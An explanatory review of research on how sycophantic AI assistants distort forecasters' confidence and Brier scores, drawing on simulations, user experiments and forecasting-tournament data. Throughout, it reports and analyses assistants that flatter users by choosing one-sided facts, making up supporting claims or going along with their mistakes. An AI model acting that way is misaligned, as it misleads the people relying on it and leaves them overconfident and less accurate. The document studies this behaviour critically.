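A forecaster who says 70% for events that happen 70% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she moves to 90% for reasons unrelated to the outcome, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Moving to 50% also gives 0.25. If she makes the two moves equally often, her forecasts still average 70%, and the increase of 0.04 equals their variance (0.2²). More generally, movement that is unrelated to the outcome and leaves a calibrated forecast unchanged on average worsens the expected score by the variance of the movement.

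Now suppose the polls reflect the race. Of every 1,000 incumbents, 700 win and 300 lose, and good polls go to 450 of the winners and 50 of the losers. Forecasters again move to 90% or 50%, but now 90% of the incumbents with good polls win, as do 50% of the others. The expected score improves by 0.04, to 0.17, whereas the same change in forecasts worsened it by 0.04 when the assistant picked polls to suit the user. A forecaster can't tell from her forecasts alone which has happened, because they are identical in both cases.

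Real assistants presumably do some of each. The next table shows what happens if only some replies suit the user and she takes them all at face value. She would score 0.21 working alone.

| Share of replies chosen to suit the user | Wins among forecasts of 90% | Wins among forecasts of 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| A quarter | 85% | 55% | 0.19 |
| Half | 80% | 60% | 0.21 |
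| All | 70% | 70% | 0.25 |

When a quarter of the replies are chosen to suit her, she is more accurate than she would be alone but no longer calibrated. She becomes less accurate than she would be alone only when more than half of the replies are chosen this way. The exact threshold is specific to this example, but the pattern may help explain how the ordinary assistant that Conlon and Schwardmann tested could be sycophantic and still make people slightly more accurate.

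*Bias, Information, Noise*, which analyses data from forecasting tournaments, separates noise in people's judgements from the valid information they extract. Slides from the business school INSEAD (2023) illustrate the difference with a forecaster who has to predict whether two coin flips will both be heads. She sees one of them, along with a flip of an unrelated coin that she mistakes for the other. She says 100% if both flips she sees are heads and 0% otherwise. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. She would score 0.19 if she ignored both flips and always answered with the base rate of 25%, even though one of the flips is relevant.

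### Counting one opinion twice

The assistant can also mislead a forecaster by giving a number. Suppose she says 80%. The assistant would have said 60% on its own, but it says 75% after hearing hers. How she should use the 75% depends on how much it reflects her own forecast.

She might average the two numbers and get 77.5%, or she might treat the assistant's forecast as independent evidence and multiply the odds. Her 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and the assistant's 75% is 3 to 1, so the product is 12 to 1, or 92.3%. The table compares these results with those she would get from the blind forecast. The expected Brier scores in brackets assume that such events happen 70% of the time.

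| How she combines the forecasts | Assistant reports 60% | Assistant reports 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Averages them | 70.0% (0.210) | 77.5% (0.216) |
| Multiplies the odds | 85.7% (0.235) | 92.3% (0.260) |

If she had kept her 80%, her expected score would have been 0.220. Averaging in even the flattering forecast therefore helps her slightly, because it is a little lower than her own. If she multiplies instead, her expected score is worse than the 0.250 she would get by answering 50%.

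Multiplying odds gives the right answer when two people start from even odds and then see entirely separate evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses this rule, known as upco, and a proof that for opinions about objective chance it in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The table's 70% event rate instead suits a case where the forecaster and the assistant have mostly read the same news. Flattery increases the overlap because the assistant's 75% already reflects her 80%, so multiplying counts her evidence twice.

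How people combine forecasts seems to depend partly on whether the forecasts come in numbers or words. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) found that people typically average numerical forecasts. But when two advisers both call an event "likely", people are more inclined to conclude that it is "very likely". An assistant that tells a user in words that their view is probably right could therefore do more damage than one that gives a number slightly favoring that view.

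People can account for overlap in their advisors' information when it is obvious. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl (2024) asked people to predict imaginary tennis doubles matches with the help of two scouts. Participants were rightly more confident when each scout had watched a different player than when both scouts had watched both players. In earlier studies, where the overlap was less prominent, people mostly ignored it. With a chatbot, the overlap is about as hidden as it could be, because a user who sees a forecast of 75% can't tell that it would have been 60% if they hadn't shared their own view.

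### A hundred rounds with a flattering assistant

In a long conversation, each reply affects what the user says next, which in turn affects the next reply. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long chats, but its model applies to any yes-or-no question.

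The simulated user starts out 50% sure that the answer is yes. In each round, she states an opinion, yes or no, with probabilities that match her current belief. The assistant looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one claim. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule. In some rounds the assistant flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. In the other rounds it reports one of the two facts at random. The researchers varied the share of flattering rounds from 0% to 100%, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

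At first she has no reason to suspect flattery, so each report for an answer multiplies her odds on it by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. She becomes more than 99% confident in the false answer once she has heard 12 more reports for it than for the true one. With an impartial assistant, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4 / 0.6)<sup>12</sup>, or less than 1%. With an assistant that always flatters, it happened in half of the conversations, because the first opinion she happened to state determined the outcome. Even flattery in 10% of rounds produced significantly more false certainty than none.

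The researchers also tested an assistant that made up random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It led to false certainty too, but less often at every level, because random errors don't build on each other the way flattering ones do.

Limiting the assistant to true facts helped but didn't solve the problem. When the user states the false answer, the assistant can agree with her if at least one of its two facts points that way, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. An impartial assistant would give her such a fact only 40% of the time. So most of the true facts she hears favour the false answer, even though most of the available facts favour the right one. An assistant that looks up its sources and cites them correctly could still mislead a forecaster in this way.

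Chandra and colleagues also made the user suspicious. She knew how the flattery worked but not how common it was, so she estimated that from the replies. She became falsely certain much less often than the unsuspecting user, but still more often than with an impartial assistant when 10% to 50% of the rounds were flattering. At higher levels, the flattery was so obvious that she discounted the replies and her confidence stayed near 50%. When the researchers paired the suspicious user with a flatterer that told only truths, false certainty was again rarer than for the unsuspecting user but still became more common as flattery increased. She was more vulnerable to this truthful flatterer than to the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

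Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, ran a similar simulation, in which suspicion reduced false certainty from about 45% of users to almost none at a high level of flattery. He then had each user talk to another person who trusted her. The suspicious users affected these listeners 85% to 95% as much as the unsuspecting ones did. Konigsberg concludes that suspicious people protect themselves but still pass on a quieter form of bias. However, he measures the effect by comparing listeners' beliefs with what they would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial assistant. A suspicious user who has learned nothing and stays at 50% has little to pass on, and this measure counts the missing information as bias passed on. A forecasting team still loses information it could have gained from an independent assistant, but that isn't the same as spreading a false belief.

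### What real forecasters have that the simulated user lacks

In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, the user learns about the world only through the assistant, whereas forecasters also read the news, check betting odds and see other people's forecasts. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticizes earlier models of this kind for the same limitation. In every 100 rounds, a simulated user who believes the false answer and talks to the truthful flatterer hears 64 reports for that answer and 36 against it, a surplus of 28. If she also found facts independently, about 60 in every 100 would support the truth and 40 would count against it, a surplus of 20 for the truth. Two independent facts per reply would therefore be enough to pull her back towards the truth. If the assistant flattered her every time and could make things up, she would need more than five per reply.

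Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which belief changes continuously. In its simplest form, the rate of change is:

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

H is the logarithm of the user's odds, so it is zero at 50%. The strength of the feedback, a, is the assistant's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. Without the assistant, the user would drift back towards 50% at a rate that depends on r. If a is less than 2r, any leaning fades. Above that threshold, even a slight leaning grows until the user settles at a confident yes or no. Strong enough outside evidence can change her mind, but evidence the assistant picks to suit her only adds to the feedback. The paper doesn't estimate a or r from real people, so it doesn't show which side of the threshold forecasters are on.

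Unlike the simulated user, forecasters also find out what happened, so they can learn from their mistakes. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that regular users already allow for some flattery, but a forecaster whose questions take a year to resolve will get little feedback on whether she is allowing for enough.

Rational updating can be a disadvantage when the evidence is rigged, which casts doubt on Chandra and colleagues' view that their rational user is the best case and that real people must be vulnerable if she is. A stubborn person who multiplied her odds by 1.1 rather than 1.5 after each report would need a surplus of 49 reports rather than 12 to pass 99%. People who give advice less weight than it seems to deserve would have some protection from flattery, but they would also learn less from honest replies.

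Few people discuss one forecast for 100 rounds, and the simulated user couldn't reach 99% in ten. But three supportive replies in a row would take her from 50% to 77%, a substantial error if the replies contained no information. She could avoid this by asking for a probability without saying what she thinks, since the assistant would then have no opinion to support, but the model doesn't include that option.

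She also can't check what the assistant tells her. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models users who can check answers, and an AI company that wants its model to seem as reliable on their topic as it is on the topics it advertises. The company doesn't benefit from agreement itself. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by moving answers further from what users already believe, because a well-informed model's answers would differ more from those beliefs. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the best policy includes some flattery, because users check agreeable answers less.

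The second habit is probably common among forecasters. Someone at 80% is likely to look into an assistant's forecast of 30% but accept one of 78% without checking it. A forecasting site that scored the assistant on every question would come closer to checking agreement and disagreement equally, and under this theory, exaggeration would be a greater concern there than flattery.

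## Experiments on certainty, self-assessment and task performance

Chandra and colleagues had to assume how a user would respond to flattery. Other researchers have varied how agreeable a real assistant was and measured the effect on its users, though not on forecasting tasks. In three of the four main studies, people with the more agreeable assistant ended up surer of themselves or did worse at their task. The fourth found no significant difference in how much users' confidence changed.

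The results differ partly because the researchers used different baselines. The agreeable assistant looks worse when compared with one that pushes back than with an ordinary one, which already agrees with people most of the time.

### One-sided facts and political certainty

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people talked briefly to a chatbot, most of them about a political issue. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, one with a chatbot instructed to question them, and one with a chatbot given no special instructions. A fourth group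 talked about owning cats and dogs, to measure how much answers change when people simply answer the same questions twice. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the chat. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, a newer model and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The disagreeable ones did the opposite.

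A third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, compared chatbots that gave facts on the user's side with chatbots that only validated the user. The one-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and certain, while validation mainly affected how much they enjoyed the chat. This fits Batista and Griffiths's guessing game, in which the choice of examples mattered more than praise.

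*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar split in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect. But the researchers assigned the slant at random, so it was closer to shared bad advice than to sycophancy.

If forecasting works the same way, telling an assistant to stop giving compliments will make the conversation less pleasant but leave in place most of what makes users more certain. Users would do better to ask for evidence against their view.

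The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The overconfidence in the paper's title partly refers to these self-ratings, which are different from giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Someone can have an inflated view of her intelligence and still be well calibrated. Such a view could affect forecasts indirectly, because a forecaster who thinks she is better than most has a reason to stay at 85% when the crowd says 60%. Rathje and colleagues didn't test this.

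### A smaller study with a more agreeable baseline

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran a similar study and found no significant difference in average confidence. They had 200 people discuss three issues (content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They gave the default version no special instructions, and told the other two to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

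Before the study, the researchers tested how well each version stuck to the correct answer when a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one. The table shows those results beside the results from the human discussions.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions that strengthened the user's opinion | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
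| Default | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

On average, people's confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The differences between chatbot versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.298). It isn't clear that the chatbots caused the rise, because every participant talked to one.

The study was also much smaller than those by Rathje and colleagues, so it could have missed an effect that they detected. It had about 50 people per version, whereas their first experiment had about 270 per group.

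A second explanation is that the default version was already agreeable. In tests where 50% would be neutral, it sided with the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time. Comparing it with the sycophantic versions therefore shows the effect of making an agreeable assistant more agreeable, which seems to be very small. The objective version stood out because its users were more likely than the default version's to lose confidence (odds ratio 5.1, 95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). However, this result rests on roughly 20 discussions against 5, and the overall test for a difference between the four versions fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056).

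The strongly sycophantic version lowered people's confidence more often than the default version did, which doesn't fit the simple idea that agreement builds confidence. This may be chance, or some people may have found its agreement so eager that it didn't reassure them.

### An assistant that disapproves

Cheng and colleagues found the largest effects. In three experiments with 2,405 people, they compared an assistant that endorsed what participants had done with one that disapproved of it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that agreed either with them or with the forum users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight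 rounds.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic assistant, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Difference from the disapproving assistant | First imagined disputes | Second imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

For the real conflicts, the researchers report the first difference as a 25% increase. This implies that people rated themselves a little above 4 after talking to the disapproving assistant and a little above 5 after the sycophantic one. The experiment had no group without AI, so we can't tell which assistant changed people's ratings.

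Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral comparison. They had found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. A forecaster might likewise assume that an assistant approves of her 80% estimate if it doesn't comment on it.

The comparison still suggests that people would be less sure of themselves if ordinary assistants were more critical, because the sycophantic chatbot in the third experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. But an assistant that always objects would help overconfident forecasters and harm calibrated ones. Suppose it talks someone down from 80% to 70%. If such events happen 70% of the time, their expected Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.21. If the events happen 80% of the time, the score worsens from 0.16 to 0.17.

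### A task with right answers

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task where advice could be shown to be wrong. They gave 24 undergraduates two machine-learning programs to fix, each with four planted errors. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

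The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% means no better than the faulty version and 100% means as good as one with every planted error fixed. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on them to a similar degree. But with the more sycophantic chatbot, they spent 47% of their time acting on bad advice that confirmed their mistakes, compared with 3% with the other.

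Bo and colleagues also measured confidence by having students rate 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before and after using each chatbot. They averaged the ratings, counting confidence in the right direction as positive and in the wrong direction as negative. Students scored significantly higher after using the less sycophantic chatbot, although the number of statements they got right didn't differ significantly. The harm from sycophancy was smaller among heavy users of AI.

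The paper describes the higher scores as better calibration, but the measure can reward overconfidence. The table uses the example of someone who is right about eight of the 12 statements. It treats a rating of 20 as a 60% probability and a rating of 100 as certainty.

| Confidence in every answer | Average used by Bo and colleagues (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
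| 20 | 6.7 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 0.33 |

This person scores five times better on the researchers' measure by claiming to be certain about every statement, but her Brier score gets worse because she is wrong about four of them.

The researchers also examined initially correct and initially mistaken beliefs separately. Neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in their correct beliefs. Only the less sycophantic one improved their mistaken beliefs. Becoming less sure of something false also improves a Brier score, so the less sycophantic chatbot probably improved students' calibration.

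The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to forecasting, because the less sycophantic chatbot had help that no assistant can have with an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a future election. A separate model compared what the student had written with the solutions and gave both chatbots a list of the student's likely misconceptions. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with those misconceptions.

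### What could apply to scored forecasts

An assistant can still correct some of a forecaster's mistakes before the event, such as a misreading of the question, an outdated figure or a wrong base rate. In the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, some participants seem to have made such a mistake by confusing bitcoin's hash rate with its price. Bo and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant that goes along with such an error could do a lot of damage. They are much weaker evidence on whether it should accept a well-informed user's forecast of 80%.

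The political experiments show which way one-sided facts push people, but not whether the change is an error. Later events can contradict a forecast that a gun-control bill will pass, but not a person's support for gun control. One-sided facts could plausibly make someone more certain of both. But a shift on an attitude scale can't be converted into percentage points of forecast probability, and people may be less willing to give up a political identity than a forecast.

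Feeling "in the right" about a quarrel is further from forecasting, since it is a moral judgement and affects how people see themselves. Sycophantic replies could have a much smaller effect on Brier scores, or none. However, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and an agreeable forecasting assistant might similarly leave out the case against the user's forecast.

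Forecasters are also often rewarded for being right, unlike the people who discussed politics or their own conflicts. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how much such rewards help. In five experiments, 3,132 people could answer or decline hard questions, which the researchers had chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong. People with access to the AI hardly ever declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people with the AI follow it less and answer more accurately, but these people still declined far less often than those without it.

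Marcoccia and colleagues tested shared bad advice rather than sycophancy, and they selected questions to make the AI fail, so their study doesn't show how often AI misleads people. But a study of sycophancy in forecasting would need to measure accuracy and confidence together, as they did. Their results suggest that scoring forecasters would reduce, but not eliminate, their reliance on a bad assistant.

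### Whether users notice, and what they prefer

Most people don't seem to notice sycophancy. After using both of Bo and colleagues' chatbots, only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to agreement. Another five noticed something else, such as the formatting, and 12 noticed no difference. Some students attributed the difference to their own questions. One who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot thought their questions to it had been uninformed.

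In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the sycophantic assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), they found it no less neutral than the non-sycophantic one. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is understandable, since people who are sure of a view tend to think a source is unreliable if it disputes that view.

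General distrust of AI gives little protection against sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. The first group trusted the reply less, but sycophancy affected both groups equally. To correct for flattery, users need to know which way it biases the advice, and they can distrust AI in general without knowing this.

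People seem to dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra agreement, so whether they prefer sycophancy depends on the alternative. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic assistant 9% to 15% higher for quality than the disapproving one and said they were more likely to use it again. Rathje and colleagues' participants also chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. Naveed and Fain's objective version scored lower than the default on five-point scales for respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52), but the sycophantic versions scored no better than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found no preference for the more sycophantic of their two assistants.

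Users may object to how an assistant contradicts them rather than to being contradicted. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both how much the assistant agreed and how warm it was, so either could explain the low ratings. Bo and colleagues' students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, even though one kept correcting their mistakes. In the paper's example, that chatbot calls the student's idea great before correcting it. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings, but the result offers some hope that a forecasting assistant could challenge its users without driving them away.

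Forecasters may be able to avoid some sycophancy without noticing it. In pilot sessions, Bo and colleagues found that when students asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved alike because they had little to agree with. The researchers therefore told students in the main experiment to start from their own hypotheses. A forecaster can do the reverse by asking for the assistant's forecast before sharing her own.

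## Forecasting teams in the Good Judgment tournaments

In the Good Judgment tournaments, people who forecast world events in online teams were more accurate than people who forecast alone, and no more overconfident. The organisers had told team members to challenge one another, so the results show how discussion can affect forecasts when the participants aren't inclined to agree. The project also combined many people's forecasts using a method that could give poor results if agreeable assistants had already made each person too confident.

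### Alone, informed or in a team

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead after two years that the sponsor stopped funding the other four groups.

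*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's experiments in those two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone, to forecast alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25. They also gave some volunteers about 45 minutes of probability training that covered base rates, averaging several estimates, and biases such as overconfidence. In the second year, teams had up to 15 members, and the 60 best performers from the first year worked in five superforecaster teams.

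Each forecaster gave their own probabilities, without having to agree with teammates, and could revise them until the question closed. The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period a question was open. The researchers used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves their figures to match the 0-to-1 scale for yes-or-no questions.

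| | Year 1, untrained | Year 1, trained | Year 2, untrained | Year 2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.195 | 0.180 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.195 | 0.170 | – | – |
| In a team | 0.165 | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| In a superforecaster team | – | – | – | 0.095 |

Seeing other people's forecasts helped a little, and joining a team helped at least three times as much, so copying the crowd can't explain most of the teams' advantage. But team members also received extra guidance on weighing evidence and criticising each other constructively, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of teammates from that of the guidance.

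These scores are for individual members. They show that a person forecasts better in a team, but not that the average forecast of 15 teammates is more accurate than the average forecast of 15 people who never speak to each other.

Superforecasters were invited because they had forecast well, so their low scores partly reflect individual ability. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much the teams added by comparing people who barely qualified for an invitation with people who barely missed one. The two groups had been almost equally accurate in the first year. In the second, an invitation improved accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations of the scores on each question (standard error 0.035). The invitation also brought training and a flattering title, so teammates may not account for all of the improvement.

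### Confidence and accuracy in the teams

Moore and colleagues checked calibration across 494,552 forecasts from three years. They measured confidence as the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome he or she thought most likely, and compared it with how often that outcome happened.

| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
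| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among untrained people, those in teams were 0.9 percentage points more confident than those working alone, and were right 2.2 points more often. The difference in overconfidence between these two groups could be chance. Still, if teammates had simply encouraged each other, confidence would have risen more than accuracy, and it rose less. Training, by contrast, lowered confidence by about 1.5 points and raised accuracy by less than one point.

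Mellers and colleagues also found that training improved calibration in both years and teamwork improved it in the second. In both years, teamwork improved resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The superforecasters were better calibrated than trained people in ordinary teams, but much of their advantage came from resolution.

Even these forecasters were overconfident when they claimed certainty. In Moore and colleagues' data, forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. In the first two years, outcomes that people called certain during the first fifth of the time a question was open happened about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those they called certain during the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to forecasters' failure to update.

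### What teammates did for each other

The project asked team members to give reasons for their forecasts, look for good evidence and challenge forecasts they disagreed with. People who commented more were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2 in each year).

Horowitz and colleagues analysed what the teams wrote. In superforecaster teams, the most talkative member typically posted three to six times as many explanations on a question as the average member. In about half of other teams' discussions, the ratio was eight or more, so one person did most of the talking. Superforecasters also wrote longer first explanations and were more likely to post further ones. One forecaster posted a rough model of how far a price might move and asked teammates to criticise it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of superforecaster teams were more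 likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions.

Superforecasters also updated far more often, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams and 1.4 among people working alone. These habits weren't randomly assigned, and keen forecasters may both talk more and forecast better, so the correlations don't show how much each habit helped.

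An agreeable assistant can supply news too, and Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant did give people useful facts. But teammates had read different things and formed their own views before they spoke. An assistant that starts from the user's forecast is less likely to mention news that counts against it, or to object unprompted. It may also discourage updating, because someone who tells it "I'm still at 80%" every Monday could get new reasons for 80% each time, even as the evidence changes.

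### When discussion helps

Human conversation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions in 211 groups, which estimated quantities such as distances, historical dates and share prices. People wrote down an estimate and their confidence in it, talked for a few minutes, and then gave a second estimate. The researchers compared each group's average before and after the discussion.

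In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Silver said that confidence rose after discussion in about 90% of cases, while accuracy improved in only about 55% to 60%. If discussion had moved the averages at random, accuracy would have improved in about half. These groups had a few minutes and no outside information, whereas the tournament teams had months, the internet and instructions to argue.

Discussion was more likely to help when the members with the best initial estimates were also the most confident. Silver and colleagues call this collective calibration and think it matters because groups tend to follow whoever seems surest. Collective calibration depends on differences in confidence within the group, so a group whose members are all overconfident can still benefit from discussion if the best-informed member is the most confident.

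Agreeable assistants could remove those differences in confidence. Suppose one of three teammates has good evidence and is 85% sure of her view, while the other two are guessing and are 60% sure of theirs. The team can use her higher confidence as a clue about whom to believe. If each of them first talks to an assistant that supports their view, all three might arrive 90% sure, and the team would lose that clue. Silver and colleagues didn't test this, but private flattery could damage a discussion in this way even among people who are willing to disagree.

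### Teams mostly reduced noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* uses the tournament data to examine why teams did better. Its model attributes a forecaster's score to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to overestimate or underestimate the probability of change across all questions. Information is the variation in a person's forecasts that correlates with outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation.

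The table shows how much each cause improved Brier scores 30 days before questions were settled, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecaster teams over ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

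Noise reduction accounted for the largest share of the improvement in every row. For people working alone, training did almost nothing except reduce noise, though its designers had meant it to reduce bias. Teams also extracted more information, as we would expect if members shared facts that their teammates didn't know.

Individual forecasts were noisy enough that a constant answer would have beaten them. Of the 191 questions used to compare trained people, about 19% ended in a change from the status quo. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but anyone who answered 19% every time would have scored about 0.15. Trained people working alone did worse, at 0.19, and trained teams did slightly better, at 0.14.

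In the model, overconfidence counts as noise rather than bias, because random errors push forecasts too far from the base rate. An assistant that makes forecasters overconfident would therefore increase noise, the component that teams improved most. The paper suggests that teams reduced noise partly through accountability. Members could see each other's forecasts, and an extreme forecast in the wrong direction lowered its author's status. Forecasters don't risk losing status this way in a private conversation with a chatbot.

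### Extremising

The Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts gave some people more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and then extremised the result, moving the crowd's probability further from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives a technical argument for extremising. Someone who should say 95% can be at most five points too high but may be much more than five points too low, so random errors pull the average, though not the median, towards 50%.

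The more important argument is that members of a crowd know different things. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each finds an independent clue that points the right way 60% of the time. If all three clues point to yes, each forecaster says 60%, and so does their average. But each clue multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they justify odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is 77%. The average is therefore too cautious, even though each forecaster was right to say 60% given what she knew.

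Extremising corrects this by raising the crowd's odds to a power greater than one. In this example the right power is three. If all three forecasters had found the same clue, 60% would have been correct. Real forecasters read much of the same news, so their combined forecast needs a power smaller than three. The teaching notes *Aggregating Forecasts* recommend more confidence in the group forecast when people bring different perspectives, but not when everyone relies on the same evidence. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that having to choose the power is a reason for caution.

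*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for moving combined forecasts away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. Suppose the base rate is 20%, and three people each find separate evidence that raises their forecast to 30%. Their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 56%. Moving the forecast away from 50% by cubing the odds of 3 to 7 would instead give 7%, even though all three people found evidence that the event was more likely. The paper also finds that the best combined forecast is less extreme than the average in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data.

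### When assistants have already pushed everyone outwards

The three forecasters in the earlier example start at 50% and find separate clues. If each then consults an agreeable assistant that adds no evidence but moves her ten points in the direction she was leaning, 60% becomes 70% and 40% becomes 30%. When all three lean towards yes, cubing the odds turns their 70% into 93%, but such events still happen only 77% of the time.

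The next table shows expected Brier scores over all questions, including those where the clues conflict. The extremised forecast uses the geometric mean of the three people's odds (the cube root of their product), cubed.

| | Each forecaster | Average of the three | Extremised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before consulting assistants | 0.240 | 0.234 | 0.222 |
| After consulting assistants | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.236 |

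The assistants make every forecaster worse, but they improve the simple average of the team's forecasts. That average was too cautious, and the assistants push each member's forecast towards 0% or 100%, which acts as a crude form of extremising. A platform that also extremises the average corrects for caution twice, and its final forecast is worse than a simple average of the original forecasts.

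So a crowd's score could improve while all its members become overconfident, and a platform that scored only the average forecast would miss the problem. The improvement also depends on people having separate evidence. If all three had found the same clue, their average of 60% would already have been correct, and raising it to 70% would have worsened its expected score from 0.240 to 0.250.

A platform could correct the extremised forecast by choosing a new power based on recent results. In this example, lowering it from three to about 1.4 would fully undo the assistants' push and restore the score of 0.222. This is unlikely to work as well with real assistants, which may push some users much further than others and may become more or less agreeable after an update. Any single power would then correct some forecasts too much and others too little.

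### When everyone gets the same answer

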